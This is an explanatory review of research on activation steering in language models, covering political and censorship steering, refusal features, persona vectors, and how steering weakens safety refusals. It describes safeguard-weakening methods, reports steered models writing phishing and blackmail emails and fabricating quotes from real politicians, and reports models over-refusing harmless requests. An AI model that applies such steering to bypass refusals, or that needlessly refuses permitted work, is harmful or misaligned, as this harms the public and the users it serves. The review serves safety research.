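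The bias study used the same procedure to reduce prejudice and to change political answers. An operator could turn up a feature for balance to make a model fairer, or turn up a feature for a political position shortly before an election. In both cases the model would keep its exam scores, and users would see only ordinary answers. Operators can already do this with prompts hidden from users, but steering leaves even less evidence. A company could use the same method to favour its own products.

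In Anthropic's tests, the model only chose from fixed answers. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studied how political steering affects free text in an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam trained a simple classifier on the model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and used the direction that best separated the two parties. On tweets held back from training, this direction ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. A contrastive vector built from the same tweets did so 71.5% of the time.

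Tam then steered the model along the classifier's direction as it completed 150 sentences on contested issues. When she steered it left, the model wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, would be "more equitable and effective". When she steered it right, it called the proposal "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, Mo Brooks, with an estimate of the tax increase. She could not trace the quotation to him. The model produced it at the lowest steering strength she tried, and in other completions it attributed invented statements to other real politicians and doctors. A reader would find such a quotation harder to dismiss than an openly partisan answer.

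Steering also changed some answers to questions that did not mention politics. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right.

Tam presents a selection of completions and does not say how many of the 150 changed as intended, but some did not. When steered either way along the partisan direction, the model opposed repealing Obamacare, the 2010 law that extended health insurance. Removing the partisan direction did not guarantee neutrality, since the model then described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". The experiment shows that steering can make this model produce persuasive partisan text, but not that an operator could rely on the method.

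A second experiment on the same model had a different outcome. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) steered with individual autoencoder features that fired almost exclusively on one party's tweets. In the base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, a feature for attacks on the Biden administration led to text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke". In the instruction-following version, the same steering left the description of the programmes balanced. Tam concluded that training had disconnected the partisan features from the model's output without removing them. The steering may also have been too weak, since at the same strength this feature moved the activations only about an eighth as far along the partisan direction as the full direction did. Under either explanation, an auditor who tested only the feature with the clearest political label might have concluded that the model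 could not be steered politically.

Tam also noted that the unsteered model gave balanced replies to all 84 of her prompts when it could answer in its own words. She argued that forced-choice questionnaires may therefore exaggerate a model's political leaning. For the same reason, Anthropic's 50-point shift on abortion may overstate how much steering would change the model's answers in ordinary conversation.

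Political steering also works outside English. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the leanings of seven models in 14 languages and shifted them by changing the output of attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens.

### Turning censorship up and down

Many Chinese models refuse to discuss subjects that are sensitive in China, or answer with the government's position. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a feature connected with this behaviour in Qwen3-8B. They compared Qwen with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once. Their crosscoder separated features that both models share from those that only one has.

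Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers turned up a feature they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, the model produced something close to propaganda. When they turned it down, the answer became more truthful. A Claude model rated the steered answers to 30 prompts, and agreement with the party's narratives rose and fell with the steering strength while the text stayed coherent. The researchers also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Turning it up made the model assert American superiority, but turning it down had no interpretable effect.

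Here too, a clear label did not guarantee an effect. The crosscoder found a readable feature for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but steering with it did not consistently change Qwen's answers. The features that did work also had off-target effects. When asked about other countries, the steered models began to write about the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness.

The most thorough measurements used a larger model and a form of contrastive vector. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested Qwen3-Next-80B on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal, with evasions and official narratives counted as refusals. Steering reduced the refusal rate from 92.35% to 23.82%. In a separate safety test, the model refused 99% of the harmful requests, the same share as before steering, but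 its accuracy on a set of engineering questions fell from 76.88% to 67.70%.

The researchers then reversed the vector and asked the model about politics around the world. Without steering, it refused 25% of these questions. Steering raised that to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary requests. They could reach 72% with a modest increase in other refusals, but when they tried to block all political questions, the model also refused most other requests. A vector that lifts political censorship in one country can therefore be reversed to censor discussion of politics in others.

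These figures measure only refusals, and García-Ferrero and colleagues did not test whether the uncensored replies were true. The safety result also comes from the best of eight vectors they tried on the large model. With the other seven, it refused between 81% and 92% of harmful requests. Two models with 4 billion parameters did worse, with refusals of harmful requests falling from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. The researchers suspect that smaller models represent all kinds of refusal in much the same way, so steering meant to permit discussion of Chinese politics also weakened their refusal to help with fraud.

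## Refusal and character traits steered in both directions

García-Ferrero and colleagues tried to make a model refuse less without losing its safeguards. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, made a model refuse dangerous requests more often without retraining it, but the steered model also refused many harmless requests and did much worse at school arithmetic. Researchers have since reduced these problems, mainly by steering only when a request looks dangerous. They have also steered character traits such as sycophancy, which affected refusal too.

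### Turning refusal up in Phi-3 Mini

Researchers from Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had gone through extensive safety training. To find candidate features, they recorded which ones were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than a hundred were active on at least two tokens of the reply. The researchers amplified candidates on 250 sample prompts and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently.

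They then tested this feature on three sets of prompts. WildGuard includes harmful requests disguised as role play or research. XSTest contains plainly unsafe questions and safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). Crescendo attacks a model over several turns of conversation. For comparison, they gave the unsteered model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) advising it to consider safety before answering.

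| Measure | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Unsafe requests refused (XSTest) | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Successful attacks (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
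| Exam questions correct (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| Questions about common misconceptions correct (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| School arithmetic correct (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model more likely to refuse, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Without steering, it refused unsafe WildGuard prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. The gap was 50 points with moderate steering and 28 with strong steering. A model that refused everything would score 100% on unsafe prompts, so the gains in the first row can only be judged alongside the losses in the fourth.

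The lower scores on exam questions and arithmetic are harder to explain. The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's answers, so the scores fell because it answered incorrectly. On MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%, the model clearly favored answer C. Accuracy fell in every subject category, including mathematics, which has no obvious connection with refusal.

To test whether the refusal feature specifically caused the loss of accuracy, the team amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy sometimes fell even further, and the model began to invent facts, such as that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from strongly amplifying any feature rather than from a trade-off between safety and ability. O'Brien and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. They used a fairly small SAE and suggested that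 a larger one with finer features might allow more precise steering.

A shorter test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had similar results. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, while accuracy on arithmetic fell from 79% to 61%.

The system prompt worked about as well as strong steering against Crescendo and barely reduced accuracy. Compared with steering, it was less effective on WildGuard and made the model refuse more of XSTest's safe questions. A developer's choice between them depends on which kind of failure matters more, but the prompt is easier to justify for a general assistant.

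### A random feature as a control

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper by Alibaba researchers, reports a similar experiment on two instruction-following Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers compared no steering, steering with a randomly chosen feature, and steering with a feature they had linked to refusal.

On XSTest, the larger model refused 68.5% of unsafe questions without steering, 95% with the refusal feature and 2.3% with the random one. Because the random feature lowered refusals, the increase must be due to the choice of direction rather than to a general effect of strong disturbance.

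The collapse of refusals under the random feature is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Under this rule, gibberish and a useful answer to a dangerous question both count as failures to refuse. They attribute the result to a general disruption of the model's behaviour, and their main results include no measure of coherence. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model complied with harmful requests, although other experiments have found that steering towards harmless topics can accidentally weaken safeguards.

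The refusal feature was also indiscriminate, partly by design, because the team wanted the model to refuse every request, harmful or not. In the larger model, refusals of safe prompts rose more than refusals of unsafe ones on all three test sets. Its refusals of safe questions on XSTest rose from 3.2% to 51.6%, and on WildGuard its refusals rose by 26 points for safe prompts and 14 for unsafe ones. In the smaller model, refusals rose about equally for both kinds of prompt on WildGuard, and rose more for unsafe prompts on the other two test sets.

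### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that a defence must do more than amplify refusal. When a model processes a disguised request as an ordinary task, it already tends to write the harmful answer, and this tendency works against the push towards refusal.

They tested this idea on 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks. One request, framed as seeking advice on a film's crowdfunding campaign, asks for help with money laundering. Their main model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, gave a harmful answer to 90.3% of the requests. The rate is high partly because they had another model revise prompts that had failed to elicit harmful answers from the Qwen model.

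When Ding and colleagues adapted the method of O'Brien and colleagues to this setting, the harmful-compliance rate fell to 65%. Only 2.3% of replies were clear refusals, fewer than without steering, and 19% were degenerate text. About three quarters of the apparent improvement came from the model producing degenerate text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which O'Brien and colleagues designed for a model with safety training. A base model refuses so rarely that there may be little refusal to amplify.

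REINS steers in two ways at once. It first lets the model begin an answer without steering and identifies the features that support that continuation. As the model writes its actual reply, REINS sets those features to zero and turns up a fixed set of features that are more active in refusals than in either ordinary or harmful answers. With both interventions, the harmful-compliance rate fell to 26.3%, 63.7% of replies were clear refusals, and 2.7% were degenerate.

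Suppressing the harmful features and turning up the refusal features worked much better together than either did alone. Suppression alone mostly produced safe replies that did not refuse. Turning up the refusal features alone produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. The researchers found the same broad advantage on three existing collections of harmful requests.

REINS still had side effects when applied to every prompt. Accuracy fell from 50% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40% to 35.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. REINS also made the model refuse more of the safe requests that the researchers had matched to the harmful ones.

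They therefore added a gate, which compares the features active in the prompt with the average pattern for harmful prompts and switches steering on only if the two are similar enough. With the gate, accuracy returned to 49.9% and 40%, and the harmful-compliance rate was almost unchanged at 26.7%. This result supports O'Brien and colleagues' earlier proposal to steer only on suspicious prompts. However, the gate is a classifier, and the defence now relies on it for much of the task of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If an attacker disguises a harmful request well enough to get past the gate, steering stays off and gives no protection.

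In the best result, about one in four of these requests still gets a harmful answer, and the evidence comes from small models. The ethics statement covers the risk of releasing harmful prompts, but not the possibility that someone could use the features the paper identifies to make a model less safe.

### The same method for repair and attack

Steering a model away from refusal makes it answer requests it would otherwise decline. A study published in *Science* in February 2026 reported this vulnerability alongside several beneficial uses of the same technique.

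The researchers described the technique in an early preprint. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, start with prompts that either do or do not involve a concept, such as Shakespearean English. They train a predictor f to tell the two groups apart from the model's activations. Because f is nonlinear, its weights don't directly supply a direction for steering. The researchers instead compute its gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at every training example xᵢ. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the prediction most. They combine the gradients in a matrix:

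M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The leading eigenvector of M is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive on average. The method retrains the predictor, using M to indicate which directions matter, then recomputes M and repeats this a few times. The leading eigenvector of the final M is the concept vector, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activations as usual.

The predictors themselves can serve as monitors. Beaglehole and colleagues combined predictors from all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B to detect invented facts. On the HaluEval test, the combined predictors were right 93.8% of the time, while GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored 65.2% when prompted to judge the same text. On the FAVA test, the figures were 68.4% and 66.9%, so the advantage depended heavily on the kind of error.

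According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the published study covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. Steering improved the translation of computer code from Python to C++. When the researchers steered a model away from refusal, it explained how to use cocaine and supplied Social Security numbers. The university says it is unclear whether the numbers were real. The preprint reports that numbers from one example passed online verification services, which does not prove they belonged to anyone. Steering also made models endorse conspiracy theories, including the claim that satellite images of a round Earth are part of a NASA plot.

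These individual examples don't show how often a steered model would comply. UC San Diego reports that finding a concept's pattern and steering with it took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples. The researchers also observed that newer and larger models were easier to steer. If that holds more generally, improving models' capabilities will not by itself make them resistant to this kind of attack.

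O'Brien and colleagues wrote that misusing feature steering requires direct access to a model's weights, and that people with such access can already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. This argument is reasonable for open-weight models, but it does not cover an interface that lets customers steer a closed model. The *Science* team could not test its method on closed models such as Claude.

### From a trait description to a vector

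A refusal is easy to recognise in a single reply, while sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts are habits that appear across many conversations. Researchers treat these habits as parts of a model's character, or persona. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used the term "persona vectors" for directions in activation space that correspond to such traits.

A persona vector is a contrastive vector made from a description of a character trait. Researchers turn the description into pairs of system prompts, one that tells the model to show the trait and one that does not, and compare the model's activations under the two. *Steering at the Source* (2026) used this approach for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and includes the wording of the prompts. One prompt for evil tells the model to focus on harming people and causing suffering. The supposedly neutral prompt paired with it tells the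 model to give ethical, helpful replies that promote human wellbeing.

This second prompt describes a good character rather than a neutral one, so the resulting vector runs from good to evil and may well include whatever the model represents about ethics, helpfulness and avoiding harm. The neutral prompts for the other two traits also begin by telling the model it is a helpful assistant. A vector labelled "sycophancy" could therefore contain something besides sycophancy, and steering with it may also affect refusal.

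In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors for sycophancy and hallucination while two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote replies. Before steering, these models expressed the traits between 4% and 34% of the time on the test's scale. At the strongest setting, the figure was below 6% in every case.

Coherence scores stayed above 89%, except when Llama was steered against hallucination, which lowered its coherence to 40%. Llama made up fewer facts partly because little of its output made sense, so the drop in hallucination is misleading on its own.

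Persona vectors can also help researchers screen training data. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that measures how far candidate training texts lie along a trait's direction. Texts that lie far along it are likely to shift the model's character, so a developer can remove them before training.

### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

Steering at run time has to continue for as long as the model is in use, and it can damage the model's other abilities. Chen and Arditi instead recommended preventative steering, in which the developer adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. They recommended it because it better preserved accuracy on MMLU.

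Adding a sycophancy vector during training can make the finished model less sycophantic, because the vector supplies some of the trait that the parameters would otherwise learn. Suppose the training examples reward flattering replies, and producing those replies requires a component of 3 along the sycophancy direction. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the model's parameters until they supplied all 3. If software supplies 2 during training, the parameters need to supply only 1. When the developer removes the vector, the component drops to 1, and the model is less sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning would have made it. If the software had supplied all 3, training would not have pushed the parameters toward the trait at all.

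Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on examples of each trait, which raised its expression to between 89% and 100%. The strongest preventative steering limited sycophancy to 28% in Llama, 60% in the smaller Qwen model and 76% in the larger one. Hallucination was harder to prevent and remained at 70% or more in all three. These results are not directly comparable with those for subtraction at run time, because Tang and colleagues applied that method to the original models, which already had few of these faults.

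MMLU scores hardly changed as the steering became stronger, and neither did coherence. But when Tang and colleagues measured refusal, they found large effects.

| Model | Harmful compliance, hallucination training: no steering | Same training with strongest steering | Harmful compliance, sycophancy training: no steering | Same training with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
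| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 48% | 48% |

These figures come from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Preventative steering against hallucination made all three models much safer by this measure, though it reduced hallucination only modestly.

The first column suggests that fine-tuning on invented answers badly eroded the models' refusals, and the steering may simply have prevented part of that erosion. A model that learns to always give an answer, true or not, might also learn to answer requests it should decline. This explanation is plausible, but Tang and colleagues did not test it. Their results also do not show that the vector would make a model safer if its refusals were still intact.

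Results on other safety tests were less favourable. On the unsafe questions in XSTest, compliance remained at roughly 25–30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% in the larger one, even where compliance on HarmBench was almost zero. With sycophancy steering, the tests gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer. The larger Qwen model did not change on HarmBench, but its compliance with XSTest's unsafe questions rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, compliance rose on HarmBench and fell slightly on XSTest. The experiments used one run per setting, so the smaller changes may be noise, but the conflict appeared in every model.

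### Steering only when the model strays

Researchers can also define a character by its distance from the assistant that a model normally plays. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses vectors of this kind, which other researchers had computed for a range of roles. If r represents the model's activations when it plays a role and a represents them when it acts as the default assistant, the vector is

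v = (r − a) / ‖r − a‖

Each role's vector is divided by its length, so that the same steering strength moves the activations equally far for every role. The researchers steered a Gemma model and a Qwen model with vectors for critical roles and measured how much less the models preferred the answer that agreed with the user. As a control, they compared each vector with ten random ones at the same strength. The ready-made role vectors rivalled a contrastive vector built specifically from examples of sycophancy.

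These vectors reduce flattery by moving the model away from its usual assistant persona, which suggests that some sycophancy is part of that persona. Keeping a model close to its usual persona could stop it from adopting a villainous one, but would not necessarily correct faults the usual persona already has.

A developer who mainly wants to keep a model from drifting into a bad character can steer it only when needed. Niklas Herbster and colleagues tested methods that do this, according to an abstract on the website of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. A simple classifier scores each token's activation for the desired trait, and software steers the activation only if the score is below a threshold.

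The researchers used malicious system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore their normal behaviour. Both constant and selective steering largely succeeded, but selective steering better preserved the models' general abilities and conversation quality. A single honesty direction also raised scores on MASK, a test of honesty, and reduced deception in the game Among Us, in which some players must lie about who they are.

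The approach resembles the gate in REINS, but it checks each token, not only the prompt, so it can respond if an answer begins well and goes wrong halfway through. The tests used prompts that openly told the model to misbehave, so they don't show how well a threshold would detect a gradual change over a long conversation. A threshold also doesn't constrain someone with full control of the model, who could alter it and steer against honesty just as selectively.

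### Whether one direction controls a behaviour

The experiments on refusal and character traits show that moving activations along one direction can change a behaviour, but not that this direction is the only way to change it. A developer who guards the direction may therefore not have secured the behaviour.

Bodin and colleagues measured how well a single vector can steer a model both toward and away from refusal. They counted how often steering made a model answer a harmful request it had refused, and how often it made the model refuse a harmless request it had answered, then averaged the two rates to get a score. They built seven vectors from different collections of examples and tested them on two 8-billion-parameter models. The best scored 0.99 on one model and 0.96 on the other. A score of 0.99 means each rate was at least 98%, so a single vector reversed nearly all of that model's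 decisions in the test.

However, Bodin and colleagues tried many strengths on each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced a coherent reply of the intended kind. No single setting achieved these rates. The weakest of the seven vectors scored 0.73 and 0.67, although all seven were supposed to represent refusal. If there were one refusal direction and every set of examples yielded it, the scores should have been much closer together.

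Different features or vectors can also change the same behaviour. In Phi-3 Mini, O'Brien and colleagues found at least five features that raised refusals when amplified, all active in a single reply. They define a feature as mediating a behaviour if changing it reliably changes the behaviour, and note that other features might do the same. Researchers also reduced sycophancy with vectors for critical roles, although nobody had built those vectors for that purpose.

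Refusal seems to have separable parts. Bodin and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and other work that found several refusal directions. The REINS experiments are consistent with this, because suppressing the harmful answer and encouraging a refusal had different effects. Ding and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the two sets of features, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because their method deliberately excluded features from the refusal set if they were just as active in harmful answers.

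Steering along a direction can also change behaviours other than the one it is named for. The hallucination vector changed refusal more than hallucination, and steering the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini impaired arithmetic. Some of these side effects may come from pushing activations too far, as results with the philosophy feature suggest, and some from vectors that mix several concepts. The experiments so far cannot cleanly separate these causes.

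Someone trying to weaken a safeguard may need to find only one direction that works, so a developer trying to protect it has to consider the other directions too. Removing the most obvious refusal feature from a steering interface would therefore not prevent users from changing how readily the model refuses.

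## Harmless features that weaken safeguards

Steering a model for an ordinary purpose can unintentionally weaken its refusals, even when the direction has no apparent connection with refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered open models in random directions and with SAE features for everyday subjects. The models then answered some harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. Other researchers have since found that refusals of harmful requests also weaken after steering a model's character, its output format or its tendency to refuse harmless questions.

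### Random directions and a feature for Portugal

Korznikov and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and disinformation. In the main experiments, they drew 1,000 random directions, steered a model with each one on every request, and had a second model, Qwen3-8B, judge the 100,000 replies.

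Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. The revised version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that steering in random directions raised the harmful-compliance rate to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. The first version, from September 2025, gave a range of 2% to 27%. It also reported that SAE features raised compliance 2 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did, whereas the revised abstract describes the two as comparable.

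The SAE features came from a public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Of 1,000 features, 353 made the model comply with at least five of the 100 requests, down from 668 in the first version. The most effective feature worked on 35 requests. Random directions had a similar effect on the same model, with 387 of 1,000 reaching five requests, so an interpretable label did not protect against this side effect.

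One of the features represents Portugal. When the researchers turned it up, the model began to write in Portuguese, as they had expected. It also answered a harmful request that it normally refuses. A developer who checked only the language of the replies would have missed this second effect and concluded that the feature worked as intended.

Most directions affected only a few requests, and a feature that broke the model's refusal of one request usually failed on another, even within the same category. This makes dangerous features hard to find by testing. If a feature breaks refusals on 5 of 100 requests and a developer tests it on ten of them chosen at random, the test will miss the problem 58% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues also report that some combined vectors weakened refusals across a much wider range of requests than single directions did.

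### Whether the harmful answers were real

A fall in refusals may only mean that the model produced gibberish, as with the random feature in the earlier Qwen3 comparison. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the judge to count incoherent or repetitive replies as safe, even if they mentioned something harmful.

They also checked the judge against human annotations of 100 replies it had marked as harmful, one for each request, and found that six were safe. They did not check how many harmful replies the judge had missed, so the true rates could be higher than reported.

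The judge's errors matter more when it marks few replies as harmful. Suppose it marks 10% of a model's replies as harmful, and 6% of those are actually safe. It has then mislabelled about 0.7% of all the safe replies. If it mislabelled safe replies at that same rate for a model where it marked only 1% of replies as harmful, more than half of the replies counted as compliance would be safe. The 13% figure is therefore more reliable than the 1% figure.

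It is less clear how useful the answers would be to a criminal. In a small case study, the researchers used a public service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company, to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a brand identity feature at the default steering settings. The model wrote a blackmail message, an email asking for a social security number, and a phishing email that posed as a warning from Netflix. It typically began with a note that the text was hypothetical or educational, then complied.

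The fraud emails could do harm with little editing. The harm from weapons or malware instructions depends on whether they are correct, and the judge could read them but not test them. The compliance rates are good evidence that the models stopped refusing, but they don't measure how much danger resulted.

### Vectors for character and opinion

Developers are unlikely to steer in random directions. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited contrastive vectors for traits that people might want to adjust, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness. They tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

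When the researchers sent the harmful requests unaltered, steering usually changed the harmful-compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined steering with simple, publicly known attack prompts, the changes were much larger, with compliance rising by as much as 57 points or falling by as much as 50, depending on the vector. A developer who tested a steered model only with plain requests would have missed most of the effect.

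The vectors' names did not reliably predict their effect on compliance. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised compliance, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. Steering towards cooperation with other AI systems lowered it, for no obvious reason. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also lowered it, and made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. That vector seems to have made the models more reluctant in general, but it also made them bigoted, which no developer would want.

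### Steering against needless refusals

Steering can be used to reduce refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether steering can do this without making a model less safe.

Researchers compared five ways of computing a steering direction on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took two precautions that a careful developer might take: they included harmful requests paired with refusals in the examples used to compute the directions, and they chose the steering strength that best separated alarming but harmless requests from harmful ones. They then tested the models on harmful requests, as written and with 25 attack prompts added to the front.

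The table gives the results for the simplest of the five methods, a contrastive vector.

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

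Steering achieved its purpose, and the models still refused most plain harmful requests. But their safety under attack fell in all twenty combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. One method was designed to preserve genuine refusals by steering in a direction perpendicular to one that represents them, but it still lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety under attack by 25 points.

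Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the activations of the Qwen model. Attack prompts disguise harmful requests, and the activations for these disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that look harmless will therefore also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because it is a two-dimensional picture of one layer in one model. If the explanation is right, a better steering vector would not be enough, because the model itself does not separate the two kinds of request.

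Steering can weaken safeguards even when it is unrelated to refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models to write their answers in JSON, a data format that other software can read. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%. The steered models also became more vulnerable to automated attacks, which rewrite a harmful request repeatedly until it succeeds. Steering models to be more compliant with harmless requests had the same side effect, and attacks on some steered models succeeded almost 99% of the time.

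In these experiments the developer controlled the steering, and the attackers could only send text and read the replies. Keeping the steering controls away from users would therefore not have prevented the harm.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the changes they found to overlap. Earlier research had identified a direction r along which activations shift when a model refuses. If a steering vector v happens to point partly against r, adding it also pushes the model away from refusing. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity:

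cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

To test the idea, the researchers summarised each vector's effect on safety in one number. If H(α) is the harmful-compliance rate at steering strength α, the effect is

s(v) = [H(α) − H(−α)] / 2α

In five of the six models, the correlation between overlap and s(v) across each model's vectors was between −0.92 and −0.95, so overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation. These models complied more when steered with vectors pointing against refusal and less with vectors pointing along it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

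These correlations are impressive, but they come from the attack prompt that showed the clearest effect, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. The researchers therefore also tried a direct test. They removed the overlapping part from each vector before steering with it:

v′ = v − (v · r)r, with r scaled to length one

Modifying the vectors reduced their average effect on safety by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If overlap with r were the whole cause, the effect should have almost disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves other directions besides r, or that later layers rebuild part of what the modification removed. Either would explain why overlap with r predicts the damage so well but causes only a fraction of it.

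Two members of the team, Li and Kasneci (2026), then used an optimisation procedure to find a better direction to remove, described in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. The procedure favours directions whose removal makes the steered model refuse harmful requests more often. The vector must also keep nearly all of its intended effect and must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The table shows average harmful-compliance rates over three steered traits and seven test conditions, six of them with attack prompts.

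| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction restored most of the lost safety, including against three kinds of attack that the researchers had not used to find the direction. The vectors then had, on average, between 88% and 113% of their original intended effect. Refusals of harmless but alarming requests rose by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original steering.

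Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part. Their results show that the vector can be repaired, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the harm. Removing only the harmful part should return a model to its original level of safety, yet both Qwen models became safer than they were without steering. The procedure rewards extra refusals, so it may have partly turned the vector into a safety measure. When the researchers dropped both limits in one test on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points.

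### General disruption

The other explanation is that refusal is fragile, and that pushing the activations far enough in almost any direction can break it. The best evidence is that more than a third of the random directions made the model comply with at least five harmful requests, even though random directions barely overlap with r. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016.

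Korznikov and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.027 between their 30 most harmful SAE features and the refusal direction r. Their other results also fit poorly with a single refusal direction. If every harmful feature worked by pushing against r, the features that broke one refusal should generally have broken others too, but they did not.

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the activations in every layer. They drew the noise afresh at each step, so it had no fixed direction. Harmful outputs still rose by up to 27% in most of the models they tested. They believe that safety training changes a model only superficially, which would explain why refusals fail before more basic abilities do.

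This disruption has to be selective, because Korznikov and colleagues counted a harmful reply only if it was coherent. Exam scores also mostly held up in Goyal and Daumé's tests. Shahani and Scheutz report that a reasoning model kept the overall structure of its solutions to mathematics problems under noise, but at the highest noise levels it solved only about one of 15 problems, compared with four without noise.

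Xiong and colleagues propose a mechanism compatible with either explanation. Safety training strongly affects the first few words of a reply, and a model that begins with an apology will usually go on to refuse. Steering for compliance or JSON makes other openings more likely, and the model then tends to answer. This probably isn't the only way steering weakens refusals, because in the brand identity case study the model often opened with a disclaimer and still complied.

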